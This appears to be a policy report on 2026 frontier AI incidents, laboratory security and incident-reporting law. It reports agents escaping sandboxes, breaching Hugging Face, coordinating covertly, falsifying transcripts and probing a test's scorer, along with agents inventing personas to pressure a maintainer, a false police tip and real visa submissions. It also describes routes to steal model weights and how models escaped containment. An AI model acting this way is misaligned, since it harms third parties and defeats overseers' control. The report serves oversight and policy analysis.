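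METR had at least secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also disclosed that it took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged a more general pressure not to criticise redactions, since doing so could lead companies to deny it access in future.

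So far the pressure has not kept METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded, as Anthropic had, that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed the decision to its expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones, so METR's influence is hard to establish.

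A government could reduce this dependence without making trade secrets public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but urges Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then examine the evidence that METR had to leave out.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known accident in an evaluation happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and cut off the models' direct internet access. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale, also took part.

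| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training runs, agents misuse an internal server for software packages, leave notes for one another there and reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff link it to a cyber evaluation and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The server fails, and responders discover that agents have gained administrator rights. OpenAI takes it offline, adds protections and resumes cyber tests. |
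| 8–13 July | Agents find another unknown flaw, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects it to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 26 August | METR publishes the independent investigation. |
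| 16 November | California sues OpenAI. |

The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login details that other people had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

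Investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigation covered 7 to 13 July, which Greenblatt notes was OpenAI's definition of the incident, so most of what the public knows about the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI.

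OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, while the METR investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. If OpenAI is right, testers could remove much of the temptation by keeping answers off the internet, but if METR is right, the problem could arise in any test with an automatic scorer. The investigators also found falsified material in 7% of the transcripts they examined, while OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors saw. These findings may concern different records, but an agent's own transcript is not enough to establish what it did.

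OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to the unsolved tasks, which made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In later experiments, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software it uses in its coding product, and their tendency to compromise systems fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. Ordinary customers were therefore probably at much less risk than Hugging Face, although these results are preliminary and come from OpenAI.

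#### The response at Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based detection. To reconstruct the attack, its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

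Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready to run on their own equipment before an attack, but does not consider its experience an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could also solve much of the problem by approving incident responders in advance, though that would not help a company unwilling to send its credentials to an outside provider during a break-in.

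#### The lawsuit

State governments reacted before Congress had passed any law on the matter. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California went furthest and sued the company. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he argues makes it a public nuisance under state law. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

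OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the problem is general.

California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), and OpenAI's own timeline lends that claim some support. Its staff saw agents using the message board in May, and the company resumed cyber tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over the server. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. If these disclosures become evidence against OpenAI in court, other developers may publish less about their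 own failures.

### Testing as a source of risk

Two weeks after the breach, the British institute had its own accident while running one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with safety filters off and internet access on. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that several cases came close and that preventing harm in them depended on human vigilance.

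The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert on 28 July. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. They had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible without going outside its scope, much like the unsolved tasks at OpenAI.

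Removing safeguards and supplying good tools makes a test more accurate, but even a small chance of an accident can cancel the benefit. The test described earlier, which catches 80% of dangerous models, is worth 0.73 per model if releasing a dangerous model does harm of 100. If testing each model had a 1% chance of causing that much harm, the expected harm would be 1, which is more than the test is worth, and it would be better to skip the test and withhold the model. If an accident did a tenth of that harm, testing would be worthwhile until the chance of an accident passed 7.3%. The accidents of July 2026 did limited damage, but more capable models could do more.

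But stopping the tests would not remove the danger. The earliest warnings at OpenAI came from ordinary training, when an agent with a spreadsheet task and no internet access tried to break into the package server. A developer that never tested for hacking would still run such agents every day, and would know less about what they could do. Policies tied to release, including rules on pre-release testing, might also never have covered the research model behind the breach.

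Both cases support the usual reply that laboratories need better containment. OpenAI had given many agents the same password for the package server and relied too much on a single barrier. It has since begun adding independent layers of protection. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access and introduced monitoring that can block an action during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluations. The changes took about two months, during which developers continued to release models.

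Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, objects that laboratories can't contain what they can't see, and that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. The December results on monitoring support her, but the record at OpenAI also points to a simpler failure. Its tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people saw them. Better detection would have helped little unless somebody had the authority and willingness to keep the tests switched off.

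## Laboratory security: preventing theft and containing models

The agents that broke into Hugging Face first had to get out of OpenAI's test environment. A laboratory also has to keep out thieves, who could steal model weights or training methods, or use powerful models that the laboratory has not released.

### What a thief could take

Whoever steals a model's weights skips nearly all the work of building it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, the thief then needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which might be worked out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. Weights are easier to guard than most secrets, though, because they fill terabytes of storage, so a copy is hard to move unnoticed, and because most staff can work with a model without being able to read its weights.

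Training methods are much harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this know-how exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Employees who leave also take it with them. A rival that learns a method still has to train a model with it, so the loss does less harm at first, but the method could improve every model the rival trains afterwards.

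An intruder who takes over an employee's account may be able to do harm with a model without copying its weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone who got into such a model before its safeguards were in place could do serious damage in a few days. The laboratory could shut the intruder out after noticing, but it could never recover stolen weights.

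### Intrusion, insiders and suppliers

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 routes to a model's weights, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them in real attacks. Many are ordinary. For example, the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update. Other routes require physical access, and the equipment can be cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180.

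The experts RAND interviewed were worried about insiders. An attacker can bribe or blackmail an employee, or have an accomplice apply for a job. Attackers can also go through suppliers, by compromising the equipment a laboratory buys, the outside code it builds into its software, or a contractor that holds its information. Outside evaluators are a risk too. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can use them to infer the model's size and parts of its design. They suggest confidentiality agreements and logs of everything a tester opens.

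An attacker needs only one route to work, so strong security on one route can't make up for neglect of the others. If ten independent routes each give an attacker a 5% chance of getting in, someone who tries them all has a 40% chance. Closing one route completely lowers that only to 37%, while halving the risk on all ten lowers it to 22%.

### RAND's five security levels

Each of RAND's levels includes all the protections of the levels below it.

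| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, no more access than each person needs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted whenever they move; outside security reviews; staff on call at all hours |
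| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to weights, and only through an interface that resists copying; approval by several people for sensitive actions; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, weights encrypted even while in use, four independent layers |
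| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection except for production use, protection equal to that for top-secret material, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

At SL2, a laboratory tries to keep outsiders out, and RAND warns that insiders are then among its biggest remaining risks. At SL3, the laboratory assumes that an attacker may already be inside, or may know of a flaw that nobody else has found, and plans accordingly.

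At SL4 the laboratory builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. A hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, can give the security team time to notice a theft. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware releases no more than 1 megabyte per second, a thief needs 23 days of uninterrupted copying. The same limit would not protect a training method short enough to email. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others expected them to fail against attackers and seriously hinder legitimate users.

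The experts RAND consulted agreed on most of what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the upper levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The requirements for the upper levels are therefore informed judgements, and RAND did not present the scale as a formal standard. In 2024 it considered that SL5 could not yet be achieved, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

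### Where the laboratories stand in 2026

Laboratories' security levels are not public, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker says that weights are still sometimes stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops. A laboratory that allows this does not meet SL2, however secure its data centres are.

At the other end of the scale, work on SL5 has moved from broad goals to a first draft of requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, argues that AI data centres need their own standard, which should let researchers stay productive and be able to be updated. Building a facility that meets the standard will take much more work, and it would be surprising if any laboratory already met it in full.

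OpenAI's failures in July are some of the best public evidence about actual security practice. Many agents shared one password for the internal package server, although RAND's SL1 limits shared accounts and unnecessary access. The server held software packages, so the lapse does not show how well OpenAI protected its model weights. But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. Evidently, a wealthy laboratory with some advanced protections can still lack basic ones.

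The attackers have also changed since 2024. RAND sorted them by money, staff and expertise, and it expected new tools to make existing attacks easier. A criminal group that can run a model as good at hacking as Astra may now be capable of operations that once required a state. If so, the measures that justified a laboratory's SL3 rating in 2024 may no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, and the laboratory could drop a level even if it keeps those measures in place.

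Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. No theft had been confirmed as of December 2025, but that is only mildly reassuring. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. Such intruders usually stay hidden for years, so a developer whose model was stolen in 2025 might not know yet.

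### Distillation through paid access

The largest documented losses since 2025 came through distillation, without a break-in. RAND had listed distillation as a route in 2024, and Anthropic has since accused Chinese developers of using it on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, described three campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the company accused seven China-based laboratories, including Alibaba, whose campaign was several times larger than the first three combined.

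| Developer accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | What the campaign sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways to rephrase politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | 151 million | Written reasoning |

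Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the Chinese laboratories bought it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The laboratories sent large numbers of similar prompts and collected the answers as training data. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind an answer, because worked examples can teach a model more than final answers do. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

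Some of the material came from people who did not know they were involved. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that resellers saved their customers' conversations and sold them to laboratories. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude, and that some of these conversations contained sensitive information from multinational companies.

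Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is roughly 850 a day per account. In the February cases, the average account sent fewer than 700 over the whole campaign. Per-account usage limits, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, should make heavy use like Alibaba's harder. But a determined developer would respond by going back to thousands of accounts that each send fewer exchanges.

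Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence. It matched internet addresses and payment methods, and found request data that corresponded to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported the export controls that the findings help to justify. Its February account includes no reply from the three developers. Anthropic also claims that their rapid progress depends in significant part on what they extracted. The number of exchanges can't establish this, because it measures how much the developers collected, not how much their models improved.

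Distillation is a safety concern because a copied ability may arrive without the original's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Tse and colleagues cite the same company for its careful staged release of GLM-5.3. Both accounts could be true, because a developer can test a model thoroughly before release regardless of what it was trained on. The most advanced models are also exposed to distillation. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the only case that involved the company's top-tier Fable or Mythos models was one of distillation.

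#### The countermeasures of October 2026

Anthropic's first response, in February, was mostly detection. It built filters to recognise suspicious patterns, shared technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that resellers most often abused. In October it announced that it had also restricted access to Claude's reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times less of that reasoning.

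If applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a cut of 90 to 99% would still leave between 1.5 million and 15 million. The upper figure is close to the total for all three February campaigns. A thousand examples have been enough to fine-tune some highly capable models, and even the lower figure is 1,500 times that. A developer might therefore still be able to copy one narrow skill, but copying a model's full range of abilities is now much harder.

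The estimate is also early and includes only the distillation that Anthropic detects. If some distillers learned to hide better, the measured volume would fall even if the real volume did not. Honest customers are also worse off if they can no longer read the reasoning that would help them check an answer.

### Containing models under development

Containment addresses the danger posed by the model itself. Unlike an outside thief, who must first break in, a model under development is already running on the laboratory's computers, often with tools and permissions that its developers gave it. In that respect it resembles an employee who might misuse legitimate access, and some SL3 and SL4 measures, such as isolated networks and minimal permissions, help with both. A laboratory could still have excellent protection against theft and poor containment. For example, its weights might be secure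 while an agent attacks other companies through an internet connection that somebody forgot to close.

OpenAI needed several attempts to improve its containment after July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level.

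A month later, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Monitors detected this, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The episode is evidence both for and against the new controls, because the barrier failed again but this time the company detected the failure and stopped the work.

OpenAI then moved its frontier training and evaluation into offline environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (the simulated computers in which agents run), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. Such tests are useful because the attackers are about as capable as the models OpenAI has to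 contain, but a later, stronger model might find a path they missed.

#### The measures of November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, brought these measures together in three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. During research, models train without live internet access, and the company monitors everything its frontier research models do. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI did not claim its environments were impossible to breach.

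The emergency stop is a central system connected to every workload in which a research model produces output. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself fails. Without this second feature, an agent or an accident might disable the stop and leave the model running.

Thirty-five seconds is fast, but it is measured from when someone decides to act, and OpenAI's staff made no such decision after the alert of 27 June. The automatic pause is probably the more important improvement because, in at least one clear case, it does not depend on a busy person's decision. It won't help with misbehaviour that stays inside the network, as the agents' takeover of the package server did at first.

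OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, a practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. For a training run, it might have to show that the sandbox withstands attack, that monitors would notice an escape and that someone could stop the run in time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. The value of such a document will depend on who can reject it, and it may become a formality if the team that wants to continue the run also judges the argument.

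Containment also ends early, because once a model passes the first review, employees use it with access to the internet and company systems. After that, OpenAI relies on its behavioural tests and on monitoring, which is getting harder. Outside parties test the most capable models and their safeguards against misuse, but the public evidence about containment comes almost entirely from OpenAI. California's lawsuit may produce more evidence, since the state alleges at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

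### What governments can add

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo accepts that AI companies already have strong reasons to protect what they own, but argues that market forces alone will not be enough. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer 10 and society as a whole 100, including the developer's loss. One security measure costs 3 and makes theft 40 percentage points less likely. This reduces the developer's expected loss by 4, so the developer will buy it without help. A second measure also costs 3 but makes theft only a further 10 points less likely. This reduces the developer's expected loss by 1, so the developer will leave it out, even though it would reduce society's expected loss by 10.

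Public money does most good when it pays for security measures that companies would not fund themselves. Companies would mostly pay for multifactor login, encryption, prompt updates and a competent security team anyway, so a subsidy for these would largely replace their own spending. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to fight distillation, and OpenAI had a damaging breach to recover from. Measures that companies would not fund themselves are more common at SL4 and SL5, where protection slows research. For example, some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, but a developer that does this alone may fall behind its rivals.

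Laboratories can't buy some of the security they need. RAND expected that a laboratory would probably need help from the national security community to put every SL5 measure in place. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is targeting a particular laboratory, or that a piece of equipment has a hidden weakness. They can also check job applicants against classified files, which a company can't do. Some of their staff know from experience how a state would attack, and RAND wants people with that experience to test a laboratory's defences from SL4 upwards. Governments also run sites that meet top-secret standards and can certify that a private site meets them.

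These contributions are mostly information and authority, so they need skilled people more than large grants. However, using a government site does not guarantee security, since RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes several American intelligence agencies. An agency that helps protect a model will also learn a great deal about it, which may worry a developer if the same government can restrict the model's sale.

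A government could also require better security instead of paying for it. In its policy paper, OpenAI calls for requiring developers, companies that host models and even users to secure the systems they control. A common rule removes the disadvantage of being the only careful laboratory, and the companies pay most of the cost. But the same obligations would suit a company as large as OpenAI better than a small competitor. A rule can't provide classified warnings or vet staff, so at the top security levels it would complement direct government help. For the basic measures, where the obstacle is neglect, a rule with inspections seems the better tool.

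### Published weights and independent development

RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. If a developer finishes training in January and releases the weights in April, even perfect security keeps them from a thief for only three months.

Security during those months can still matter, because the developer may test the model and decide not to publish it, and that decision has an effect only if nobody has already taken the weights. Security also continues to protect what the developer keeps back, such as its training methods, its next model and any version with the refusals removed. A developer of open-weight models therefore has good reason to secure its laboratory, though less reason to protect a model to SL5 if it intends to publish that model.

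Laboratory security also cannot stop others from building an equivalent model. RAND notes that others can reproduce a model's abilities without stealing it if they have enough computing power, data and knowledge of methods. Better security makes that route more attractive by comparison. A state that fails to steal an American model can put the same money and engineers into training its own.

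## Incident reporting: duties, gaps and the record of other industries

When a laboratory's defences fail, other laboratories can avoid the same failure only if they hear about it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, counts both near misses and events that caused harm as incidents. Most legal reporting duties that now apply to frontier developers are much narrower.

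### From detection to correction

Somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. A developer can search its own agents' records, a provider can watch its customers' requests, and a victim can see damage to its own systems, but none of them sees everything. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose agents had broken in.

The company then decides whether the event qualifies, usually with incomplete facts and on legal advice. If it does, the company notifies an authority. California requires a short report giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute.

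A bare report that AI agents had escaped a sandbox would not show an analyst how worrying the escape was. The analyst would also need to know how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, whether staff had seen earlier warnings and how long they took to regain control. Arnold and Llerena (2026) list these and other questions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and want agencies to have investigative powers to get the answers.

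The next step is to warn others. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. This is good evidence that a report can lead another company to find failures it had missed. The report in this case was a public statement rather than a confidential filing.

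Finally, someone has to correct the fault and check that the correction works, or the same accidents can keep happening even if an authority records them well. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that developers plan how to fix each failure and that authorities follow up.

### Slow detection and the Philadelphia police tip

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms (ABC News,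 *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026).

The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it in their records marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. But Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and did not tell the police until 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) notes that Anthropic said it told them as soon as its technical review was complete, though it had stopped the test on the day it found the tip.

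A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened the 81-day delay by at most nine days. The rest of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. The company had started reviewing old transcripts in July, beginning with cybersecurity tests, and reached the tests it considered lower-risk last.

Delay matters more when the behaviour repeats. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another test, in which a Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. If someone had noticed the first, the company might have prevented the others.

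Anthropic's search for break-ins illustrates how much effort detection can take. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which models also had internet access. Staff discovered this in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the company found no further case as severe. A search this large is evidently feasible, but only if the developer has kept the records. GovAI therefore wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve.

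### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition of a "critical safety incident". The New York governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking the Californian law. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes a duty to report serious incidents, and the code of practice sets the deadlines for developers that sign it.

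| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| What counts | Access to or theft of weights that results in death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage); deception of the developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The same four categories | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights |
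| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, from learning of the model's involvement |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
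| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may share reports within government | Similar to California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
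| Near misses | Only within the deception category | Only within the deception category | No general duty |

Under the definition in these American state laws, a developer would have no duty to report the theft of a frontier model's complete weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, until somebody was hurt. By then the authorities might already know that something was wrong. The EU code treats such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a five-day deadline for reporting it.

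New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline start at different points, so comparing their lengths alone can make New York's look stricter than it is. According to the governor's memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's period starts when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident occurred. A developer that investigates for a month before deciding may still be on time. The new office can write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it might be able to limit how long a developer can take to decide.

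The penalties also differ. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million in the EU, hundreds of times the $1 million that California could seek for one violation. The California penalty is small compared with the damage a bad report can do to a large developer's reputation or share price.

#### Why the Hugging Face breach may have fallen outside the law

No one died or was physically injured in the breach, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena therefore consider only the deception category. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

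They think the first condition is arguable, because the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, but public accounts in July did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The second condition is arguably met, because the evaluators were testing for hacking skill and had not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties.

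METR's investigators later found falsified transcripts, which are further evidence of deception but not of catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, though the European rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

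More generally, the definition is flawed because a developer often has to investigate before it can know whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require the information before a report is due. They would base the duty to report on whether an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field or reveals a security failure. To limit the burden, a company could send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem, and could report less serious events periodically.

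That proposal would produce many more reports, and a small state office could struggle to tell which ones matter. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer on carrying out SB 53, counts this triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report defends the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence the state can check. It also concludes that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, so the group knows the subject from both sides but is not fully independent.

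California must send its legislature an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's list of required reports. It may contain very little if the Hugging Face breach was below the threshold.

The federal government has started to build its own system for reporting incidents. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process, Hoefer reports. That month NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. New York can let developers meet its reporting duty by following federal rules instead, according to Davis Polk, so a weak federal standard could lower the state's requirements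 as well as simplify them.

### Jailbreaks found by outside researchers

Suppose a university researcher finds a universal jailbreak for a hosted model. The state laws do not require the developer to report it, because nobody has been hurt. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public, but only about the critical safety incidents that developers must report. In practice, the researcher can tell the developer, publish the method or keep quiet.

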